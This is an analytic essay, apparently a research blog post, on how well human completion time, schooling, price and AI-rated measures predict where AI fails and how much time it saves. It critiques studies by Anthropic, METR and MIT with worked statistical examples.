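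The estimate of the time people spend with AI has been tested much less. Claude has to estimate how long the user spent reading, thinking and typing, and it has no record of what happens after the conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude estimated that planning a curriculum took 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours. A teacher who then spent two hours correcting the plan would have saved far less. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, such as 56%, 26% or 14%, and sometimes none, though many tested older models.

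METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses the same ratio of estimated times, calculated for each person and day. With coding agents, the rater must also identify which messages a person typed, because one agent can start another and write instructions for it. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes.

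### AI models as judges of success

In their January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues also had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded. They tested simple and more elaborate versions of their questions, and for some, including the one about success, the simple version agreed better with a human researcher. Asking Claude to reason before answering substantially improved its two time estimates and its estimate of how much freedom the user had given it, so they used reasoning only for those three questions. They consider all nine new measures, including prompt schooling, directionally accurate.

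As with prompt schooling, the human ratings cover only conversations with user feedback. People probably leave feedback when they are especially pleased or annoyed, so success or failure may be unusually easy to recognise in those conversations. If a user thanks Claude for a formula and later finds that it is wrong, the transcript still looks like a success.

Claude is also grading its own work. Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar problem with a grader based on GPT-5 that they trained to imitate their experts. Overall, it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% between experts, but it agreed less often on work by strong OpenAI models. They connect this to earlier evidence that language models often favour their own answers. This is a good reason to have a different model do the grading, though it doesn't show that Claude overrates its own work.

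Ratings also depend on how much of the work the rater can see. Claude rated 67% of conversations on Claude.ai as successful but only 49% of the records from business customers, although it estimated that the business tasks were shorter, at 1.7 hours on average compared with 3.1. Appel and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives the user a chance to correct mistakes. But each business record contains only one prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so some of those tasks may have succeeded in later steps that weren't in the record.

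### When one model supplies every number

Appel and colleagues find that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, software requests would take people an estimated 3.3 hours, and Claude succeeds at 61% of them, while requests for help with everyday life would take 1.8 hours, and Claude succeeds at 78%. But this finding may be circular, because the same model estimated both length and success from the same transcripts, so errors in one can be correlated with errors in the other.

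Suppose that every task in a sample takes an hour. Half of the conversations are messy, with many corrections, and half are tidy, but Claude succeeds on 60% of the tasks in each half. The messy ones look harder, so the model rating the conversations estimates two hours for each and judges that 50% succeeded. For the tidy ones, it estimates one hour and 70%. Success then appears to fall from 70% to 50% as tasks get longer, even though all the tasks take the same time.

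More generally, let t be the logarithm of a task's true length and s its true success, and let u and v be the model's errors in estimating them. A researcher can calculate only

cov(t + u, s + v) = cov(t, s) + cov(t, v) + cov(u, s) + cov(u, v),

where cov, the covariance, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the truth, the last three terms are zero and only the real relationship is left. Noise then makes the correlation weaker but doesn't create one. In the example, cov(t, s) is zero, and the whole pattern comes from cov(u, v).

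Circularity can also hide a real decline in success as tasks get longer. In 2025, Anthropic's prompt asked how long a professional would need for "the tasks done by the Assistant", and the January report used almost the same wording. If Claude gave up halfway through a four-hour job, the model estimating the time might count only the completed half, which would make failed tasks look shorter than they are. The true relationship is therefore not necessarily weaker than the measured one.

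Speedups have a further problem, even when the errors are unrelated. Suppose three tasks each take an hour without AI and 20 minutes with it, and a model estimates the time without AI at 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The estimated speedups are 1.5, 3 and 6. A chart of speedup against task length would show AI helping most with the longest tasks, because overestimating the time without AI raises both the estimated length and the estimated speedup.

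Appel and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the relationships between their measures are intuitive and consistent. I would expect the same from a model that was guessing, since it has read a great deal about which kinds of work are long and difficult. Measures from separate sources are better evidence. In METR's tests, the times come mostly from people and a program scores the results, and success still falls as tasks get longer. Win rates in GDPval also fall with task length, and there experts reported the times and graded the work as separate jobs. The decline in success on longer tasks is therefore probably real, but Claude's ratings alone can't establish how steep it is.

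Researchers could reduce the problem by having one model estimate the human time from the user's first request alone and a different model judge success. That way, the same messy conversation couldn't distort both ratings. The models might still make the same errors because of similar training data, so researchers would still need some recorded times and human judgments of success.

### Can noisy ratings still rank tasks?

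Anthropic mainly defends these measures by arguing that they don't have to be exact to be useful for comparing tasks or tracking changes over time. This isn't very convincing for individual tasks, because Claude's rank correlation of 0.44 implies that it would put two random software jobs in the right order about 65% of the time, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

Averages are much more reliable than single estimates. Suppose one kind of task takes twice as long as another, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of three, at random. Comparing one estimate of each kind gives the right order about two thirds of the time. With 100 estimates of each, the averages of the logarithms are in the right order almost every time.

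But averaging doesn't remove errors shared by all the estimates for one kind of task. In the 2025 study, Anthropic reports average times of 2.0 hours for management tasks, 1.8 hours for legal tasks and about half an hour for food preparation. If Claude overestimated management tasks by 12% relative to legal ones, legal tasks would actually take longer. Reversing the order of management and food preparation would require a relative error of more than a factor of four. I'd trust the second comparison but not the first, however many conversations were averaged.

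Time estimates can rank tasks correctly by length and still rank their speedups incorrectly. Suppose a short task takes 15 minutes without AI and 10 with it, and a long task takes eight hours without AI and two with it. The true speedups are 1.5 and 4. Now suppose Claude estimates both times with AI correctly but, as it did with the software jobs, overestimates the short task's time without AI and underestimates the long one's, at 30 minutes and four hours. It still has the tasks in the right order, but the speedups become 3 and 2, so AI seems to help more with the short task.

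## How well do human measures of difficulty predict where AI fails?

AI succeeds less often on longer tasks in METR's tests, in GDPval and in Claude's conversations. Without that pattern, researchers would learn little about AI from even a perfect measure of human effort. But success falls much faster with length in some sets of tasks than in others, and forecasts depend on how fast it falls.

The success-duration slope measures how well human completion time predicts where AI fails. It is the change in the log-odds of AI success when human completion time rises tenfold. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. A slope of zero would mean that human completion time doesn't help predict where AI fails.

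Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, estimated a slope of −0.27 for text-based tasks from nearly the whole US economy. When these researchers, who work at MIT's FutureTech group, re-analysed the software tasks of Kwa and colleagues, they got −1.08. The two slopes imply very different success rates for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks:

| Human completion time | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
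|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The title of the MIT paper describes two ways models could improve. If the slope is steep, a better model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at a narrow band of tasks, which hits the people who do that work like a crashing wave. If the slope is flat, a better model does slightly better on every task, like a rising tide.

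The contrast may be even larger than the table suggests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope on its original suite as about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. At that slope, a model's success rate would fall from 60% to 17% when tasks become ten times longer. The −1.08 slope is probably shallower because it comes from a single curve combining models as different as GPT-2 and o3, and averaging steep curves that fall at different points produces a flatter one.

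### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 task descriptions from O\*NET. They used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 tasks for which a language model might reduce the time needed by at least 10%. They then used GPT-5 to write six instances of each task. Each instance is about 150 words long and includes all the information needed to do the work. For example, an instance might describe a particular customer's complaint, with an instruction to write a reply. The results so far cover 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

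The researchers gave the instances to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and capped the answers at 700 words. The evaluators were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that an instance was realistic, rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems.

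Evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. Answers rated 1 to 3 needed substantial or complete rework, and those rated 4 to 6 were useful after editing. A 7 was just good enough to use as is, an 8 matched an average worker's answer, and a 9 was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The slope of −0.27 is for success defined as a score of 7 or more.

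AI succeeds less often, on average, at tasks that take people longer, but task length is a poor guide to whether a particular answer will be acceptable. When Mertens and colleagues sorted tasks into ten groups by length, length explained 91% of the differences in average success between the groups. With a hundred smaller groups, it explained 37%. For single answers, the pseudo-R², which measures how much a prediction improves on guessing the average every time, was only 0.005.

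The kind of work is one of them. This table shows some of the 22 job families, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Job family | Success rate | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
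| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 0.06 | −0.31 to 0.43 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.46 |

Success rates in legal work and repair work differ by 19 percentage points, nearly three times the drop associated with a tenfold increase in task length. (The repair tasks include only those a model can do in writing, such as explaining a fault.) In half of the job families, the slope of success against task length is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For healthcare practitioners, this is fairly good evidence of a flat curve, but for lawyers, with only 600 ratings, it mostly reflects a lack of data. Still, no family's interval is close to a slope of −1.08.

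Model size and release date affect the curve differently. Models with more than 100 billion parameters outperform smaller ones most on short tasks, so their slope is steeper (−0.32, compared with −0.23 for smaller models). Models released in 2025 outperform earlier ones by about the same amount in log-odds at every task length, which is the main evidence for the rising tide.

### Why is the slope so flat?

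Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their MIT curve is flatter than METR's. The shortest tasks explain little of the difference. Kwa and colleagues included tasks that take a person only seconds, which models almost never fail and which could make the METR curve steeper, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Mixing strong and weak models, which could flatten the MIT curve, doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because with few exceptions the curves for single models were no steeper than the combined one. Nor does mixing occupations, because comparing tasks within the same occupation flattened the slope further, to −0.17.

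Errors in the estimated durations could also flatten the curve. If an evaluator estimates eight hours for a two-hour task, the result is plotted at the wrong duration, and many random errors of this kind hide part of the decline. The researchers found in a simulation that half of the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 5.5 to make a true slope of −1.08 appear as −0.27, which they consider implausible.

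But the simulation treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors to them. In reality, any errors are already in the reported durations, so the true durations vary less than the reported ones and smaller errors are enough. Roughly,

measured slope = true slope × (variance of true log durations / variance of reported log durations).

A tenth of the reported durations are half an hour or less, and a tenth are 25 hours or more. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, a median error of a factor of about 2.4 would produce the whole gap. An error that large is plausible. When METR checked experts' estimates, about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, which corresponds to a median error of a factor of about 2.1. Errors of that smaller size would make a true slope of −0.54 look like −0.27. Measurement error probably can't explain the whole gap, because the true durations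 would then span only a sevenfold range where the reported ones span a fiftyfold range. But it could account for much more of the gap than the simulation suggests.

Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks matters more. In their model, a task is a chain of steps, and one fatal mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time and a hundred-step task 0.6% of the time. Success rates therefore fall steeply with task length if longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on each other, and gradually if they don't. A program that has to pass every test is close to the steep case, while a memo with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send.

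The subject of the work alone can't explain this, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is only −0.29. The form of the tasks probably matters more. Evaluators estimated that the computing tasks would take 20 hours on average, but 20 hours of programming usually produces far more than 700 words. Some evaluators may have had the whole job in mind while rating a short text about it. The researchers point out that a word limit should hurt long tasks most, making the slope steeper, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words. Both points are fair, but they assume that a model would have attempted the full job if it had more room.

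The instances also leave out much of what makes long work hard. Because the prompt contains every fact, the model doesn't have to find the right file, ask a colleague what a request means or notice that last week's decision was wrong. GPT-4's screening removed tasks that seemed unsuitable for a language model, and GPT-5 rejected instances that a text answer couldn't complete. The evaluators judged answers by reading them, so if they miss more mistakes in long, complicated tasks, success rates on those tasks will look too high. The flat slope is good evidence about self-contained written work, but it doesn't show that AI could carry out a two-week project nearly as well as a two-hour one.

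### Length without difficulty

The step model also helps explain results from other kinds of work. In tests of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of less than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects the decline is small because a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger effect, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of the video. Doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no decline.

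Video length is a dubious measure of human effort, since a person can skip to the right scene. But even human completion time can miss the main source of difficulty. *OSWorld 2.0* classifies computer tasks as hard for agents based on five models' average scores. By this measure, 76.3% of tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours and 44.4% of those that take less than 30 minutes. Human time is clearly somewhat predictive here, but an agent can still fail a short task if it has trouble seeing the screen or clicking in the right place.

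Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, depending on the domain. METR mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours on software tasks.

### How a flat slope shortens the doubling time

Mertens and colleagues report that the task length at which the best models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This looks much faster than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found, but most of the difference comes from the slope of the relationship between success rate and task length.

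Suppose that a model's log-odds of success are

α + δR − b log₁₀T,

where T is the human completion time, R is the model's release date in years, δ is the yearly gain in log-odds and b is the size of the slope. Doubling T raises log₁₀T by 0.301, which lowers the log-odds by 0.301 × b. Newer models make up for that loss once they have gained the same amount, so

doubling time = 0.301 × b / δ.

For the best models of each period, the slope b was 0.308 and the yearly gain δ was 0.411, or about 0.034 a month. This gives a doubling time of 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.034, or 2.7 months. With the same yearly gain and a slope of 1.08, the doubling time would be about 9.5 months. In both cases, models that start at a 60% success rate on tasks of a fixed length would improve by roughly ten percentage points in a year. The doubling times differ because, on a flatter curve, the same rise in success is equivalent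 to a larger increase in task length.

Progress in log-odds was slower on the MIT tasks than on METR's, although comparing only the doubling times would lead to the opposite conclusion. On METR's tasks, a slope of 2.0 and a doubling time of seven months imply a gain of about 1.0 a year, two and a half times the 0.411 on the MIT tasks.

The MIT results for different quality standards show the same problem. For answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time is 1.6 months, so progress seems faster than at the minimum standard. But the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimum standard, so progress is slower by that measure. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly flat curve can produce an extremely short doubling time with almost no additional automation, and they prefer to report changes in success rates.

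A flat slope also makes the horizons hard to interpret. The equation for all 41 models together is log-odds = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀T, where T is human time in minutes. Taken literally, it puts the 50% horizon at about 100 hours and the 80% horizon at less than three seconds. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, the 50% horizon was only four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. METR considers human time too weakly related to success for a horizon to be meaningful if most models' slopes are below 0.25 per doubling of human time, or 0.83 per tenfold increase. The pooled slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is only 0.08 per doubling.

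So the doubling time of 2.7 months shouldn't be used as independent confirmation that METR's trend is accelerating. The change in success rates is easier to interpret. The best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, models would succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on length. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast. The study's newest models are now more than a year old, so it can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

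### Horizons from everyday use

Appel and colleagues estimated horizons from what people ask Claude to do. In business traffic through the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. If those two groups centre on half an hour and six hours, the slope is roughly −0.6, between MIT's and METR's. In chats on Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the line has to be extrapolated to about 19 hours before it crosses 50%. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models available at the time, was about two hours.

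A user in a chat can correct mistakes and break up a long task. Someone who asks for a business plan can correct the market analysis before Claude starts on the budget, which turns one long task into several shorter ones with a check after each. The 19 hours therefore describe a person and a model working together. Claude also supplied the durations and judged success, which causes problems of its own.

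Even with perfect ratings, these horizons couldn't be compared directly with METR's, because users choose which tasks to bring. Suppose that half of all tasks suit Claude and half are awkward for it. It succeeds at 80% of the suitable tasks and 60% of the awkward ones when they take one hour, and at 70% and 10% when they take ten. If users brought every task, the success rate would fall from 70% at one hour to 40% at ten. But a one-hour task takes little effort to try, while a ten-hour task takes time to set up, so users might bring all the one-hour tasks and only the suitable ten-hour ones. Measured success would then be 70% at both lengths, and the slope would be zero even though Claude is much worse at ten-hour tasks overall.

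Selection can also hide progress. If a new model succeeded on 40% of the awkward ten-hour tasks and people began to bring them, the measured success rate on long tasks could fall even though the new model was better. For this reason, Appel and colleagues warn that better models won't necessarily do better on their chart. Their figures are useful for describing which requests currently work, but they can't replace a test in which every model gets the same tasks.

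Schooling predicts success even less well than time does in these data. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks whose prompts took less than a high-school education to understand and 66% for tasks with college-level prompts. Selection could also flatten this relationship, and the schooling needed to understand a prompt understates the difficulty of many programming requests.

### Difficulty inferred from AI's own results

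These comparisons all test whether a human measure of difficulty predicts AI success. Item response theory instead uses test results to estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker at the same time. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a student's score depends on which questions the student happened to get.

In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, the probability that model j succeeds on task i is

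p = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ).

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's curve, θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty. The model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time if its ability is greater by 1. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures.

The Rasch model is better than average success rates for ranking tasks by difficulty when different models have tried different tasks, because it also estimates how strong the models are. If five out of ten weak models solve one task and five out of ten strong models solve another, both tasks have a 50% success rate, but the second is harder.

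The two-parameter version adds a discrimination parameter aᵢ for each task:

p = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)).

A task with a high aᵢ sharply separates strong models from weak ones. If aᵢ is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on the task, perhaps because the grading is nearly random.

The fitted difficulty reflects whatever makes models fail, including things most people wouldn't call difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, note that it can be affected by broken tasks, overly strict grading and familiarity. A missing file makes a trivial task look extremely hard, while a hard problem looks easy if its solution was in the training data.

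Fitting difficulty also requires the models to attempt the task first. Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in advance, using features such as the wording of the task and how uncertain several language models were about a worked explanation of it. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the fitted difficulty, which fell to 0.23 on benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, these correlations correspond to putting about 64% and 58% of pairs of tasks in the right order.

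A poor difficulty measure can easily look good. One common test takes a random success and a random failure, and checks whether the predictor gave the success the higher probability. A predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still passed 71.5% of the time, because successes come more often from strong models. A proxy for task difficulty should have to beat that result, not just the 50% expected from chance.

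### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to test the assumption behind METR's curve, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, and described each task's difficulty as

difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + remainder.

The family effect allows groups of similar tasks to be harder or easier than their length alone would predict. METR's method makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian allow any smooth curve that never falls.

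The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

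Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that a human measure of difficulty should have. A measure is predictive if it is informative about AI's success, and comparable if equal steps on its scale represent equal steps in difficulty. Human time predicts AI's success across METR's suite as a whole, but only weakly within the flat stretch. Its steps are not comparable, because its relationship to AI's success changes along the scale.

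Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight and curved versions are nearly the same, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of the latest horizons.

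It doesn't undermine the long-run trend either. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their horizons and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers seem to track ability very well, but they are less reliable as literal measurements in minutes, at least for models whose horizons fall in the flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian also measured how often a model succeeds every time or fails every time on the same task, a pattern METR had noticed with GPT-5. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, and runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so whether a model succeeds depends heavily on factors other than length.

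All of this applies to tasks of up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the line to stay straight for longer tasks. If it flattened again there, horizons would rise quickly without much gain in ability. METR's November 2026 update includes longer tasks, so a similar analysis of its results would be valuable.

### Working backwards to human time

If difficulty for AI follows human time closely enough, researchers could use it to estimate how long people would take without timing anyone. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried this in three steps:

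1. They fitted the two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks at once, so that all the tasks were on one scale of difficulty.
2. On METR's 170 original tasks, they fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.
3. They used that line to convert the difficulty of other tasks into minutes.

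The line fits METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81. The fit is this high partly because the tasks take from seconds to hours, and even a rough measure will separate the shortest from the longest. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the estimates had an R² of only 0.45 against the fastest human solution times, although 92.3% were between half and twice the recorded time. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates matched annotators' broad time categories better than those by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did.

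With these inferred times, Liu and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to the trend in the original METR study. This agreement is encouraging but not fully independent evidence, because METR's tasks and human times define the scale. Like an Elo rating, the method also can't reliably estimate the difficulty of tasks that every model fails, and Liu and colleagues left those tasks out of the Cybench comparison.

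A more basic problem is that inferred human times can't show whether human time predicts AI failure, because they are themselves inferred from AI failures. If agents keep missing a moving pop-up window that a person can close in two seconds, the method might infer that the task takes a person hours. The method is most reliable for tasks similar to those used to set its scale.

The fitted curves do support one of the MIT findings, that human time separates AI's successes from its failures better in software with a clear test than in open-ended work. On METR's tasks and SWE-bench, success rates fell much more steeply with estimated human time than they did on GDPval's office work and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Liu and colleagues had an AI model grade the GDPval work, so noisy grading could explain some of the flatness of that curve.

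### Price and cost

METR reports that the success of OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of real freelance software jobs, was not significantly related to a job's price range. Harder jobs usually cost more because they take longer or need a more expensive person, so price might be expected to predict where AI fails. The result is also surprising because the skills involved resemble those in METR's own tests. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa still couldn't explain it.

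Freelance prices may depend on much more than effort. A client whose shop can't take payments might offer $1,000 for a repair that takes ten minutes once somebody finds the faulty line of code, while a client in no hurry might pay very little for each of many small improvements. In that case, price would measure what a result is worth to the buyer, which can be a lot even when the work is easy.

The amount of computing AI uses is more clearly linked to pay. Anthropic counted the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in work conversations and matched the conversations to occupations. A typical conversation matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one matched to the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as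 those about editors' tasks.

The relationship between tokens and wages has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist may need years of training to say safely whether two drugs interact, but only a paragraph to write the answer. The kind of output accounts for about 44% of the relationship, since conversations about better-paid work more often involve things like apps, which take a lot of text to produce. Token counts also rise when the user keeps asking for changes. They therefore measure how much text the work involves, and a model can fail after using very few tokens or very many.

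Another proposal is to measure a task's difficulty by the combined cost of the human and AI labour it takes. If an engineer who earns $80 an hour spends two hours on a repair and uses $20 of AI, the cost is $180. This is more practical than timing people who work alone, because few professionals now want to do a long software job without AI, and this measure lets them work as they normally would. It also handles teams, because everyone's hours are added together, and it counts an expert's hour as more than a beginner's.

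The drawback is that the cost changes whenever AI does. Suppose that a year later the same repair takes half an hour of the engineer's time and $10 of AI, for a total of $50, but is exactly as hard as before for a person working alone. Evaluators could cost one fixed set of tasks in mid-2026 and a separate set in 2027, and use each only to compare models with one another. But they couldn't tell from the costs alone whether the 2027 tasks were easier or AI had just made them cheaper.

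## Which work does AI speed up, and how does the answer depend on the proxy?

Anthropic's January 2026 report concludes that AI speeds up demanding work the most. Appel and colleagues calculated the average speedup for each O\*NET task in the Claude.ai data and compared it with the years of schooling a person would need to understand the prompts. The speedup was 9 for tasks at 12 years of schooling (high school) and 12 for tasks at 16 years (college). Claude's success rate was slightly lower on college-level tasks (66%) than on tasks below high-school level (70%). The researchers report that accounting for this reduces the advantage of the more complex tasks but doesn't eliminate it.

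These speedups are larger than most users report. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people about tasks that AI is well suited for. Only 26% of US adults who use AI at work said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, a speedup of at least 4, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. But even if Claude's estimates are too high for all tasks, the comparison between college-level and high-school-level tasks could still be right. Whether it is right depends on the human completion time in the numerator of the speedup and on what happens when the AI fails.

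### Why long tasks show large speedups

Claude estimates that requests for help with software development take an average of 3.3 hours without AI and 15.8 minutes with it, while requests about everyday life take 1.8 hours and 14.7 minutes. Dividing these averages gives speedups of about 12.5 and 7.3. The software tasks take 83% longer without AI but only 7% longer with it, so nearly all of the difference in speedup comes from the time tasks take without AI. If every conversation took exactly 15 minutes, the speedup would be four times the number of hours a task takes without AI, and a chart of speedups would only show how long tasks take without AI.

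Software prompts also need more schooling to understand. Appel and colleagues plot speedup against schooling without holding task length constant, so their chart could look the same if schooling had no effect on speedup and college-level requests tended to involve longer tasks. Comparing only tasks of similar length, such as those that take one to two hours, would help separate the two explanations.

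People may spend about a quarter of an hour with a chatbot whatever they are working on, but the work they do afterward, which the estimate leaves out, probably takes longer for longer tasks. If checking and finishing the result takes a fifth of the time the task would take by hand, the software tasks take 55 minutes with AI and the everyday ones take 36. The speedups then fall to 3.6 for the software tasks and 3.0 for the everyday ones, a difference of 20% instead of 70%.

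Checking may also take longer when the work needs more expertise. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same scientific task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. If their checking outside the chat follows the same pattern, estimates based on conversations miss the most time on the work that needs the most expertise.

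### What a failure costs

The simplest way to allow for failures is to multiply the speedup by the success rate. This gives 9 × 0.70 = 6.3 for the high-school tasks and 12 × 0.66 = 7.9 for the college ones, so the college tasks keep their lead. (This is only an illustration, because the 9 describes tasks at exactly high-school level and the 70% describes tasks below it.)

Multiplying the speedup by the success rate is correct if people can ask the AI again until it succeeds and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. An attempt takes T/s, where T is the human time and s is the speedup per attempt, and an AI that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. The expected time is therefore T/(s × p), and the overall speedup is s × p. But in METR's tests, a model usually succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, which suggests that asking again mostly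 wastes time when the AI can't do the task.

Suppose instead that the person does every failed task by hand. The formula for AI that sometimes fails then becomes

speedup = 1 / (1/s + 1 − p),

because 1/s is the time spent with the AI as a fraction of the human time. For the high-school tasks this is 1/(0.111 + 0.30), and for the college tasks it is 1/(0.083 + 0.34). Both come to about 2.4, so the college tasks lose their lead. Moving from a speedup of 9 to one of 12 saves another 2.8% of the original time, while a success rate four points lower means redoing another 4% of the work. The mismatch between the groups matters little here. If success at exactly 12 years of schooling were 68%, the first speedup would be 2.3.

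Most failures probably fall between these cases, since people can often repair a partly right answer. If a repair takes half as long as doing the task from scratch, the speedup is 3.9 for the college tasks and 3.8 for the others. The college tasks have the larger speedup only if the average repair takes less than about 70% of the from-scratch time.

The same calculations for other groups in Anthropic's data give even less consistent rankings:

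| Group | Ignoring failures | Asking again until it works | Redoing failures by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school-level prompts | 9 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| College-level prompts | 12 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Everyday life | 7.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Software development | 12.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| All Claude.ai conversations | 12 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Business API records | 20 | 10 | 1.8 |

The last four rows are rough because they use ratios of average times. Still, the order reverses in both pairs if people redo failures by hand. AI then saves more time on everyday requests than on software, although the software requests are longer and need more schooling. Business use drops from the largest speedup to the smallest because only 49% of its records count as successes.

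The success rates also depend on who is judging. Claude rated its own conversations, whereas the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, counts a project as a success if a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent met that standard on 15.8% of projects. At that success rate, even an AI that worked 12 times as fast as a person would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.08 if someone had to redo the failed projects. The test uses whole projects, such as floor plans and 3D models, which are far harder than most chats.

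The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. It tuned the judge to match people's overall acceptance rate of 3.3% for four earlier agents, but the judge then badly overrated two newer models. A judge that is accurate on average can start to overrate work when the work looks better. If Claude has the same weakness, and if flaws are harder to see in college-level work, the true success rate falls with schooling by more than the reported four points.

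### Where length helps and where it hurts

Human completion time has two opposing effects on speedup. A longer task leaves more time to save, but the AI is more likely to fail at it. The balance depends on how steeply AI success falls as task duration increases. This success-duration slope was −0.27 on MIT's written tasks and −1.08 in the MIT researchers' re-analysis of METR's software tasks.

To see how much the slope matters, suppose that a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, that every task takes 15 minutes with AI, and that people redo failures by hand:

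| Human completion time | Speedup with a slope of −0.27 | Speedup with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 hours | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 hours | 1.9 | 1.2 |

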